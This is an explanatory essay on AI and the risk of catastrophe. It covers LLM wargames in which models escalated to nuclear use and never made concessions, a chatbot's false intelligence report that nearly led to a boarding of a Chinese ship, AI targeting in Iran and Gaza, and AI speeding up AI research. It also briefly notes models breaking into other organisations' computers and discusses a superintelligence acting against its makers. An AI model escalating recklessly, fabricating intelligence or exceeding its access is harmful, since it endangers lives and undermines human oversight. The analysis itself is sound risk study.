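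The widely quoted 95% figure refers to two different results. Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95% of games, and at least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports the first in its headline and quotes Payne on the second. Neither result measures all-out war. A game counted toward the second result even if one side used only a single weapon, and some games lasted 40 turns.

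Even the figure for battlefield use may be slightly too high. Payne counted every action above a certain level on the ladder, but two of the higher levels are threats to destroy cities, which a state could make without having fired anything. This happened three times, so the count may include up to three games with no nuclear explosion.

Only one of the three all-out attacks was deliberate. Gemini chose it in a scenario that described the enemy as about to strike first. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose lesser actions, and the accident rule escalated them to all-out attacks. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had ordered several battlefield strikes, which it called "strictly limited", and the program turned them into an attack on cities.

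GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when there was a deadline. It used battlefield nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games, but in all eight of its games with a time limit. In one timed game, it mostly held back for 18 turns and then struck on the nineteenth, just before time ran out. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne couldn't be sure that the time limit alone explained the change.

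The models' options included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but no model chose any of them in 21 games. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent backed down 25% of the time. The figure was only 18% after a move at or above the level of battlefield nuclear use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne calling the models "sanguine" about crossing the nuclear threshold.

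### How much the games prove

The scoring explains some of this aggression, because it made concessions a bad strategy. After each turn, territory moved towards the side that had taken the more extreme action, and a large enough lead won the game. Threatening to destroy cities gained much less territory unless either side had already used a nuclear weapon. The score counted territory and military strength but not civilian deaths. In one scenario, models were told that failing to act first meant "certain destruction", and in another, whoever held more land on the last turn got everything.

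The rules matter, though they can't explain everything, because the three models behaved very differently under the same ones. Every game in Payne's tournament had a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout. By contrast, *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes simulated crises that rarely produced decisive victories and mostly ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

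The tournament also had no human players, so Payne's results can't show that AI models are more willing than people to start a nuclear war. Singer quotes a *New York Post* headline that called them more willing than their "human counterparts", and he considers it accurate. Results from Lamparth and colleagues give that comparison some support. Payne notes that the historical record may make humans look more restrained than they are, because no crisis between great powers has yet led to nuclear use.

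The games are better evidence of how AI models would advise a government than of whether they would launch nuclear weapons. An official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious, and might then have relied on it in a crisis with a deadline. Different models would also have given the same government very different advice. The models' willingness to use battlefield nuclear weapons is also worrying because, according to Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the United States, China and Russia all want tactical nuclear weapons that are "more usable" in regional wars.

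But nobody can convert the 95% rate in these games into a probability of war. There were only 21 games, newer models have replaced the ones that played, and a model may recognise that it is in a game and act differently. Most importantly, the models played the leaders, and no government has given a model that role.

### Would any leader give AI the decision?

In a June 2026 essay, Singer argues that no government will ever let AI make nuclear decisions. He cites Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025, which calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and a late 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, which found none for a project that would use AI for nuclear decisions.

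This evidence is useful but fairly thin. Section 1638 binds one country, and as Singer admits, governments can change laws or ignore them. The agreement between Biden and Xi is a statement without inspections, and it covers two of the nine nuclear powers. An army is unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects in a public request for bids, so their absence from the 9,000 doesn't tell us much. That absence is at least consistent with the work of Maas and colleagues, who in 2023 found little sign that any state seriously wanted to automate its nuclear command.

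Singer's political argument is stronger. Leaders are very confident in their own judgment, and he doubts they would let AI pick a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. Dictators are even less inclined to share power. In China, launch authority belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. Armies also have less use for AI in nuclear war than in conventional war. They need help finding a missile launcher that moves every hour, but most nuclear targets are large and fixed, so planners can choose them in advance.

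The argument doesn't account for leaders who expect to be killed before they can order retaliation. Even a very self-confident leader might want a system like Perimeter to guarantee it. Some American defence commentators have called for a similar system that uses AI, though senior officials have rejected the idea.

Automation might also help a government make threats. An enemy may doubt that a human leader would order mass killing, but a leader's reluctance wouldn't stop an automated launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective in this way, and Payne notes that their survey experiments found some support for it. So leaders have at least one rational motive to delegate the launch decision. The system would most likely be a backup that somebody switches on in a crisis, which is also when a false alarm would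 be most dangerous.

### How humans might start the war themselves

Singer believes that AI is making nuclear war more likely through arms racing, miscalculation and speed, even though no machine will order it.

The first is that an AI race makes everyone feel less safe. In earlier races a country could come second and still protect itself. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, yet its navy fought the British to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. With AI, leaders seem to think second place means losing everything, possibly for good. In a crisis, a government that believes this may take risks it would never have taken in a naval race, including the strikes on data centres that Turchin and Denkenberger described.

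The second mechanism is miscalculation. AI-generated images have already fooled powerful people, and Singer reports that leaders in the United States and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, have reacted to such images or spread them. Chinese war games include practice in deceiving an enemy's AI. It is also very hard to know how good a rival's military AI is. Spies can't assess software by counting it, as they can with ships, and the first real test of one army's AI against another's will probably be a battle. Americans in the 1950s wrongly believed they were behind in bombers and missiles, even though those could be counted.

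Singer also worries that leaders believe AI favours whoever attacks first. European generals thought the same about railways and fast-firing artillery before 1914, and didn't learn they were wrong until trench warfare began. Their belief helped turn an assassination into a war within weeks.

The third mechanism is speed. According to Singer, AI-enabled guidance lets new gliding missiles steer around sensors and defences, so defenders detect them much later. This could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. People under such time pressure tend to seize on the first idea suggested. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy's advisers proposed some of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to drop them.

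The missiles are a real problem, but AI is only a small part of it. Maas and colleagues treat them as a separate trend that would raise nuclear risk with or without AI. Satellites can still detect the launch of such a missile, although they can't show where it will land. The Irregular Warfare Center adds that Russia is developing anti-satellite weapons, which could remove that early warning too.

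AI has a more direct effect on speed in conventional fighting. Suppose two fleets have automated defences, and one fleet's system mistakes a manoeuvre for an attack and fires. The other fires back, and each reply is one and a half times as heavy as the last. After 12 replies the fire is about 130 times as heavy. If people take an hour to approve each reply, this takes half a day, and their governments have time to telephone each other. If machines reply every ten seconds, it takes two minutes, and a president may not hear of the battle until it is lost and someone is suggesting a nuclear strike.

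The speed is dangerous because the replies keep getting heavier. If each reply were 80% as heavy as the strike before it, the twelfth would be about 7% as heavy as the original attack, and faster machines would end the fighting sooner. The settings that armies choose in peacetime could therefore matter as much as their systems' speed. But programming defences to reply weakly invites the enemy to test them.

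### What AI advice does to human judgment

Slovic and Lin, a psychologist and a security scholar, focus on the mind of the person who gives the order. In a passage quoted by Werdmuller (2026), they write that "ordinary human fallibility—amplified by machines—may be enough", even if AI doesn't launch a weapon, recommend a strike or intend any harm. They expect AI to magnify people's blind spots, make crises escalate faster and bury leaders in information.

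Both have long studied these blind spots. Slovic and Lin (2020) argued that people think mostly through quick, intuitive reactions, which kept our ancestors alive but may be the worst way to make a nuclear decision. Quist's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions* highlights two of the effects they study. One is *psychic numbing*, in which a million deaths feel hardly worse than a hundred thousand. The other is the *prominence effect*, in which people with conflicting goals choose the one easiest to defend, such as national security, even if they sincerely value the others.

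*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments on such biases with nearly 3,000 Americans. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to use them as the expected number of dead American soldiers rose. People appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians could come to support it if the alternative was a strike that would kill millions.

AI could trigger these reactions by accident. A system that summarises a crisis for the president might put American casualties in the first line, because officials always look for them there, and set a "limited" nuclear strike beside a much larger one. If presidents react like the people in the experiments, this summary would make the limited strike easier to accept, even with every number correct and no recommendation.

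Human advisers do this too. Generals know that a president offered three options will often pick the middle one. But a president can hear from several advisers who disagree, and may know which of them always favour military action. If they have all asked the same AI system, the president may hear one opinion several times and take it for a consensus. Warning systems that make the same mistakes create the same problem.

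The evidence for this part of the argument is indirect. The survey respondents weren't presidents and faced no real crisis, and the experiments measured how people respond to information rather than to AI. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, part of the same research, also recommends decision-support systems as one safeguard. A well-designed system could show a president the same choice in several ways, or point out that nobody had mentioned the civilians.

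### Delegation or advice?

Singer is probably right that full delegation is unlikely, but it could still matter if it is dangerous enough. Suppose each nuclear power has the same small yearly risk of launching because of false information, and AI advice doubles that risk everywhere. Suppose also that delegation would multiply the original risk by 100, but each country has only a 1% chance of adopting it. On average, advice then adds 100% to the original risk and delegation adds 99%, so they are about equally worrying. If the chance of adoption is 0.1%, delegation adds only about a tenth as much risk as advice.

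These numbers are invented, but they show what one has to believe to rank delegation as the larger danger. Leaders guard this power jealously, so a chance well below 1% seems reasonable for a system that could start a war while they are alive and in contact with their forces. That seems too low for a Dead Hand in a country that fears a surprise attack. In other cases, advice is the larger danger, mainly because governments already use AI for intelligence and analysis and have no plans to stop.

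The existing commitments deal mainly with delegation. Section 1638 and the agreement between Biden and Xi keep the final decision with a human. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people tend to imagine somebody like Stanislav Petrov in that role. But Petrov had reasons of his own to doubt the machine. A president whose intelligence, casualty estimates and list of options all come from AI may have nothing to check them against, and could start a war by mistake while still following the rule.

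Even if a country delegated no nuclear decisions to AI and took no advice from it, a rival could still use AI to track its submarines. The country might respond by putting its missiles on higher alert, which would make any false alarm more dangerous.

Overall, AI seems more likely to raise the risk of nuclear war than to lower it. Better warning would reduce the risk only if governments kept their sources independent and used the extra minutes to think, whereas fear of a rival's AI could raise it without any change in policy. The size of the increase is much harder to estimate, because no war between nuclear powers has ever begun with a mistake by AI, and simulated games are no substitute for real cases.

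## What military use of AI has shown so far

Armed forces have used AI in several wars. If military deployment is as dangerous as some argue, this record should include AI errors that human checkers missed, some of which nearly caused a war between major powers. The false report about a Chinese ship fits this description best.

### The Chinese ship

The story comes from a CNN report by Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which describes events in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) retells it in the most detail.

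An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst didn't notice the error and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had produced it, and called off the interception.

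The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because the commanders who read the report couldn't see that a chatbot had done the analysis. People know to be wary of an answer in a chat window, but a report in the usual format suggests that somebody has done the usual work.

Defense One (2026) describes research that helps explain why the analyst missed the error. Researchers at Wharton found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the model's judgment even when they know it is wrong. A Princeton paper found that chatbots' tendency to agree with their users gives people false confidence. An analyst who already suspected the ship would have been especially easy to mislead.

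CNN's sources did not all vouch for the same things. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints the passage that sets out who said what:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and one other source |
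| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

The claim about war therefore comes from one unnamed person, but TechSpot stated it as fact in the headline *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*. Campbell wrote that the United States nearly attacked the ship, although CNN's sources described a boarding. In October, Slashdot reported in the headline of its summary of the Gebru and Bender op-ed that AI had nearly sparked World War Three "last month", but only the news report was a month old. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation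 over AI-generated information* contains a smaller mistake that matters more for judging the risk. It credits the analyst with finding the error, which would mean that the person using the AI had checked its work. According to CNN, other officials found the error after aircraft had already taken off.

### Would a boarding have led to war?

History suggests that boarding the ship probably wouldn't have led to war. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, but inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious and Washington refused to apologise, but nobody fired a shot. In 1999, after planners relied on faulty maps and databases, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. That was much worse than boarding a ship,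 and it led to riots and a diplomatic crisis but no war.

The comparison is imperfect because China had agreed to the search of the *Yinhe*, whereas armed Americans dropping onto a deck in the middle of another war might have met resistance. China is also far stronger now than it was in the 1990s, so its leaders might feel less need to back down. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* predicted that a boarding would cause a significant diplomatic incident, which seems the most likely outcome. War was possible, but several more things would have had to go wrong.

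The discovery is more reassuring if somebody always re-examines the intelligence before an armed boarding, because then the system worked, though late. The next false report may get through if officials looked only because one officer happened to be suspicious. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting. This makes it more plausible that the false report was caught by chance.

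### Thousands of targets in Iran

AI played a much larger part in the war with Iran. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, describing the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Singer estimates that US forces hit more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House tally of more than 13,000 in 38 days. Both work out to about 350 a day.

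The main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to sort through drone footage. According to Klare, Maven now combines radar signals, satellite images and intercepted messages into one picture of the battlefield. An officer can ask it for a list of targets, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. It then proposes which unit should attack each one and with what weapon. After the strike, it reviews the damage reports and draws up a new list. Anthropic's model Claude, which was added to the system in late 2024, summarises documents. Human officers still approve the strikes.

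Rudaw cites a *Washington Post* report that adding language models raised Maven's capacity from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000. It also quotes Palantir's chief technology officer as saying that finding a thousand targets in Iraq in 2003 took 50 to 100 analysts six months, while one person did the equivalent for Iran in two weeks. That is at least a 600-fold saving in labour. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but even a tenth of that saving would change how armies work.

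Many critics worry that people can't check targets at this speed. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a September hearing in Washington about this concern. But speed alone doesn't make checking impossible. Spending an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would take 125 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, and the Pentagon could certainly provide them if it chose to. However, The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support* cites a *Wall Street Journal* finding that oversight was "underinvested".

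### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Most of the victims were children. Published death tolls range from over 150 to nearly 200.

Many people immediately suspected AI. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), blames an "AI-enabled target recognition error". A language model wrote that summary, which is labelled "AI generated" at the end.

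The evidence suggests that human error, rather than AI, was to blame for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said the site was probably on a list of fixed targets that American analysts had compiled over decades. The site lay inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the analysts had missed or failed to record that part of the compound had become a school. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school even appeared in Iranian business listings.

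Some of these sources may have wanted to protect the reputation of military AI, but later reporting supports them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a *Los Angeles Times* account of the investigation. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and noted them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its replacement is years late. Officials reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

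AI might well have prevented this strike, because a program that compared each target with a public map could have flagged the school for a human to examine. The outdated database would also have been dangerous in 1999, as the Belgrade bombing showed.

AI may still have played a role. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls the strike a human error, but says AI tools were "almost certainly involved" in other steps, such as tracking the target or choosing the weapon. Klare mentions a preliminary military assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision, whereas Albergotti's account is that people made the list. Whichever is right, AI's speed makes old mistakes more dangerous. If one entry in 200 is out of date, an air force that hits 20 targets a day makes a wrongful strike about every ten days and has time to investigate each one. At 1,000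 targets a day, it makes about five wrongful strikes in a day, before anyone has investigated the first.

Minab was horrific, but it is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Choosing the wrong targets can kill hundreds or thousands of people in a war like this one, but killing a large part of humanity would require a war between much stronger powers.

The course of the war may be more relevant. O'Connor (2026) found in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that almost nine months after the attack, Iran was still striking US forces and few tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials told him that the AI had mostly worked as designed. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory. If AI makes leaders expect quick wins, they may start wars they would otherwise have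 avoided, including one against a nuclear power. O'Connor doesn't show that this is why Trump attacked Iran, and leaders were overestimating their armies long before AI.

### Gaza and Ukraine

Feldstein told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that armies had already used AI targeting in Ukraine, Gaza and Lebanon, but that the scale of its use set Iran apart.

The best-known account of targeting software in Gaza appeared in April 2024, when *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army used Lavender's lists knowing that about one name in ten was wrong, and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military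 denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its systems only helped analysts.

If the officers' figures are right, the list contained about 3,700 people who shouldn't have been on it, and one officer could have approved the whole list in five weeks. In the failure over the Chinese ship, the people in charge stopped as soon as they learned that the AI was wrong, but the officers say those in charge in Gaza knew the error rate and accepted it. Better software or more training about automation bias wouldn't have fixed that, because people had chosen to tolerate the errors.

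In Ukraine, AI is mostly used to sort information. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says that both sides use it to process data and select targets. It cites a Ukrainian minister who said in 2025 that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month.

AI also steers some attack drones for the last few hundred metres of their flight. Pilots usually control these drones over a radio link, which the enemy can jam. With *terminal guidance*, the pilot picks out a vehicle or trench on the screen, and the drone's software tracks it and steers towards it, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. By the definition used earlier, a drone like this isn't an autonomous weapon, because a human chose the target, but nobody can call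 it off once the link fails.

The technical gap between these drones and the swarms in *Slaughterbots* is narrowing, and the main remaining difference is the choice of target. Ukrainian developers know the risks. One said in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) that the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

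Ukraine also offers slight reassurance. Its army has used AI against the forces of a nuclear power for years, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. But that AI helped find tanks and guns, so this is little evidence that the Kremlin could safely use AI to judge whether a nuclear attack had begun.

### Faster adoption

In January 2026, before the war with Iran, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an "AI Acceleration Strategy" to create an "AI-first" force. AI would support everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. The Jerusalem Post quotes a memo that promised to put America's leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", at every level of secrecy. According to RUSI, officials who control costs can now review any military exercise that doesn't use AI.

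The Pentagon's older AI safeguards are still official policy. Schuler notes that they require AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and people to exercise appropriate judgment over it. But different parts of the military use different tools and safety procedures, and they have no single standard for verifying what AI produces. RUSI says that the government has made deep cuts to the offices responsible for reducing civilian harm.

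More use means more errors even if the tools keep getting better. If three million people each asked AI one work question a day, and one answer in ten million led to an operation based on a falsehood, there would be about 110 such operations a year. The true rate could easily be a hundred times lower, and most of the operations would be trivial. Still, one analyst using a chatbot was enough to cause aircraft to be launched, and the strategy is meant to have many more analysts working this way.

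Rivalry is part of the reason for the hurry. In CNN's account, officials say that the United States must not fall behind in case it has to fight China. This pressure is what we would expect if the military argument is right, although there is also some pressure toward restraint. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that some Chinese officials were privately discussing arms control for AI. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, told the paper that they seemed more interested in this than in limits on nuclear weapons.

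### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest test of whether anyone can restrain military AI came just before the attack on Iran. The New Republic's *Who's Deciding Where the Bombs Drop in Iran?* reports that the Pentagon had begun to demand that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, and on 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop them. EurAsian Times quotes him as saying that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

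The Pentagon responded by saying that it would cut ties with Anthropic and label the company a "supply chain risk". Within hours, OpenAI signed its own deal, while claiming to have kept the same exceptions, according to QOSHE's *Can the Military Prevent AI From Going Full Terminator?* (2026). Trump declared that the whole federal government would stop using Anthropic's tools, but hours later he launched the attack on Iran using them, as The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported.

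Removing Claude was slow. Euronews (2026) wrote in March of a "challenging transition", and RUSI compares it to a complicated divorce because the military has to untangle people and knowledge as well as software. Klare reported that by May the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from providing services and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. In September, Biddle revealed that the Pentagon had requested a tool that rarely refuses, which suggests that it still wants fewer restrictions from its suppliers.

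Anthropic refused to compromise its principles and lost the contract, so its refusal did little to limit what the military can do. A company's restrictions work only if its competitors impose them too or if the customer has no other supplier. The refusal did cause the Pentagon some delay and trouble, and OpenAI evidently thought it worth claiming the same exceptions.

The exceptions also wouldn't have prevented either of the year's best-known failures. The analyst who asked about the ship wasn't using an autonomous weapon, and people approved the strike on the school. So far, the errors have occurred in uses Anthropic had accepted, in which AI informs and a human decides.

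Militaries have so far mostly used AI to advise people rather than to attack on its own. Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to take humans out of targeting altogether. But *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses fully autonomous weapons that are already being tested. In one test that went wrong, in June 2025, an unmanned US Navy boat capsized a support boat and threw its captain into the water. The AI Incident Database (2026) attributes the accident to software failures and human error.

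### What near misses can tell us

The record so far supports several premises of the military argument. Armies have given AI a large part in choosing targets, they are adopting it quickly because they fear their rivals, and at least one serious error got past both the user and the user's commanders. No AI error has yet started a war, let alone a nuclear one, and it is hard to tell what a handful of near misses implies about a disaster that hasn't happened.

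One way is to break the disaster into steps. The numbers here are invented:

| | Hopeful case | Worrying case |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors each year that lead to an operation against a nuclear power | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody catches an error in time | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that an uncaught error starts a war | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chance that the war becomes nuclear | 10% | 20% |
| Resulting chance of nuclear war each year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

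Over thirty years the risk would be about 0.03% in the hopeful case and 26% in the worrying one. Both would produce nine or ten caught errors in a typical year, so they would look much the same from outside for some time. Near misses help us estimate the first row, and enough of them would help with the second. They are almost no help with the last two, which depend on how leaders in Washington and Beijing behave once something has gone wrong. The *Yinhe* incident and the Belgrade embassy bombing are better evidence of that behaviour, and they suggest lower numbers.

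A near miss can be good news, because it can be evidence that the checks work. Suppose the checks on AI reports catch either 99% of serious errors or only half, and both seem equally likely. If five serious errors then occur and the checks catch all of them, the odds are about 30 to 1 that the checks catch 99%.

That calculation works only if we also hear about the failures, and in war we often don't. The ship error was reported because somebody caught it and four people talked. If AI wrongly identifies a warehouse in Iran as a missile store and an aircraft destroys it, the strike is counted as a success. The Minab strike became known because the building was full of children. The known cases therefore probably overstate how often people catch mistakes.

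Civil aviation deals with this problem by collecting confidential reports of near misses from pilots and controllers, including ones that nobody else noticed. The reports are useful because a small mistake on a runway often has the same causes as a fatal one. Military AI has much less reporting of this kind. The capsized boat and the school provide little evidence about the risk of nuclear war, which would have very different causes. The ship is more informative because it involved false intelligence, a rival nuclear power and commanders who were ready to act.

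Even so, the officials who stopped the boarding had more time than a president would have during a missile warning. If they needed two hours to trace the report back to a chatbot, we can infer very little from their success about what people could do in ten minutes. Checks that usually work may all fail together when everyone is frightened and in a hurry.

The long peace between nuclear powers is also inconclusive. By the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, 81 years without a nuclear attack is compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 3.7%. Language models have been in wide military use for only two or three years, so the absence of an AI-caused war so far rules out hardly any level of risk.

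These errors are evidence for the military route only to the extent that AI adds to the number people would have made anyway. Human analysts got the *Yinhe*, the Belgrade embassy and Minab wrong without a chatbot's help. AI could reduce mistakes of that kind while introducing new ones, such as a confident report about cargo that doesn't exist. Finding out which effect is larger would require error rates for intelligence reports written with and without AI under similar conditions. An army could measure these before a crisis by having two teams work on the same material, one with AI and one without.

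## Could one AI system pull far ahead of everyone else?

The superintelligence route requires AI to speed up AI research enormously, one project to keep the resulting lead, and the leading system to act against its makers' wishes. This route has no wartime record because nobody has yet built the system it depends on, but events in 2026 provide some evidence about these conditions. OpenAI began to publish figures on how much of its research is done by AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain why their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

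### Is AI speeding up AI research?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, tracks the company's coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. In October they completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved watching a training run for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

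Researchers choose which tasks to hand over to agents, and OpenAI warned that these choices may have changed between March and October. The doubling overstates the improvement if researchers learned to pick tasks that agents do well, and understates it if they started handing over harder work.

A 46% success rate is a long way from automated research, because a project consists of many tasks. If a project has ten tasks and each independently has a 46% chance of needing no help, the chance that the whole project needs none is 0.46¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,400. At March's rate it was about 1 in 2.4 million, and at 90% per task it would be better than one in three. Agents could therefore go from needing a person in almost every project to managing many alone without any single dramatic advance. People still step in often. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over an earlier six-month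 period, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Researchers are certainly using the agents more. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a recent trend that can't last long. Another year of monthly doubling would bring the median to almost $10 million per researcher per day, and OpenAI would run out of chips or money well before then.

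Heavier use of AI agents doesn't necessarily mean more research output, though. In a forum comment, Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, says that OpenAI researchers' use of agents has risen about tenfold since July and the lines of code they change about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost stopped growing. Grendel1209 uses this to question the idea that AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a doubling at one company should be visible at the other. The number of experiments is an imperfect measure, since agents may help people choose better ones. Experiments per active experimenter did reach a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown substantially, and eWeek notes that this makes it hard to say how much the agents contributed.

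In a survey in OpenAI's report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents. If six people with agents do the work of ten without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The answer about computing power implies a factor of about 1.4. The question was hypothetical, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Still, the rest of the evidence fits a real speed-up of somewhat less than double, which is far from an explosion.

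### Why faster research need not run away

Whether a speed-up in AI research leads to further speed-ups depends on what the research needs besides thinking and coding. Suppose one advance in AI takes ten weeks, with six spent thinking and writing code and four spent waiting for experiments to run on expensive chips. Suppose also that each advance produces better AI, which halves the thinking and coding time for the next one.

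If research were only thinking and coding, the advances would take six weeks, then three, then one and a half, and any number of them would fit into twelve weeks. But if every advance also needs four weeks of experiments, then however clever the AI becomes, progress can never exceed one advance every four weeks, which is two and a half times the original pace of one every ten weeks.

So the outcome turns on the experiments. This table gives the number of weeks each advance takes under three assumptions about them:

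| Advance | Experiments always take four weeks | Experiments get 10% shorter each time | Experiments get 10% longer each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd | 7.0 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| 5th | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 10th | 4.0 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| 20th | 4.0 | 0.5 | 24.5 |

If experiments keep getting shorter, progress keeps accelerating, and any number of advances would fit into a year. Experiments could get shorter if AI designs smaller ones that give the same answers, or gets more work out of each chip. They could also get longer, because researchers answer the easy questions first and because an idea that works in a small model needs testing in a large one. More chips would help in every case, but companies can't build data centres in a few weeks.

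Research speeds up at first under all three assumptions, so a company that measures a speed-up today can't tell from that alone whether an explosion is coming. The plateau in experiments at OpenAI is what one would expect if computing power were already the limit, but a few months of data from one company aren't enough to show that it is.

Open-ended research may be another limit. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents that do well on defined tasks do poorly when they have to find their own way through a research problem. If people still have to do that part, better coding won't shorten the time it takes. The article acknowledges that it is unclear whether self-improvement depends on open-ended research. It also gives a good reason to distrust any list of bottlenecks, because few people realised how much AI would depend on new energy infrastructure until companies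 were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

People who follow the field closely disagree about whether AI will suddenly take off. The futurist Ramez Naam made the sceptic's case in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), when many AI researchers and entrepreneurs believed a sudden take-off was coming. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried enough to call for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not.

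### Is anyone far ahead?

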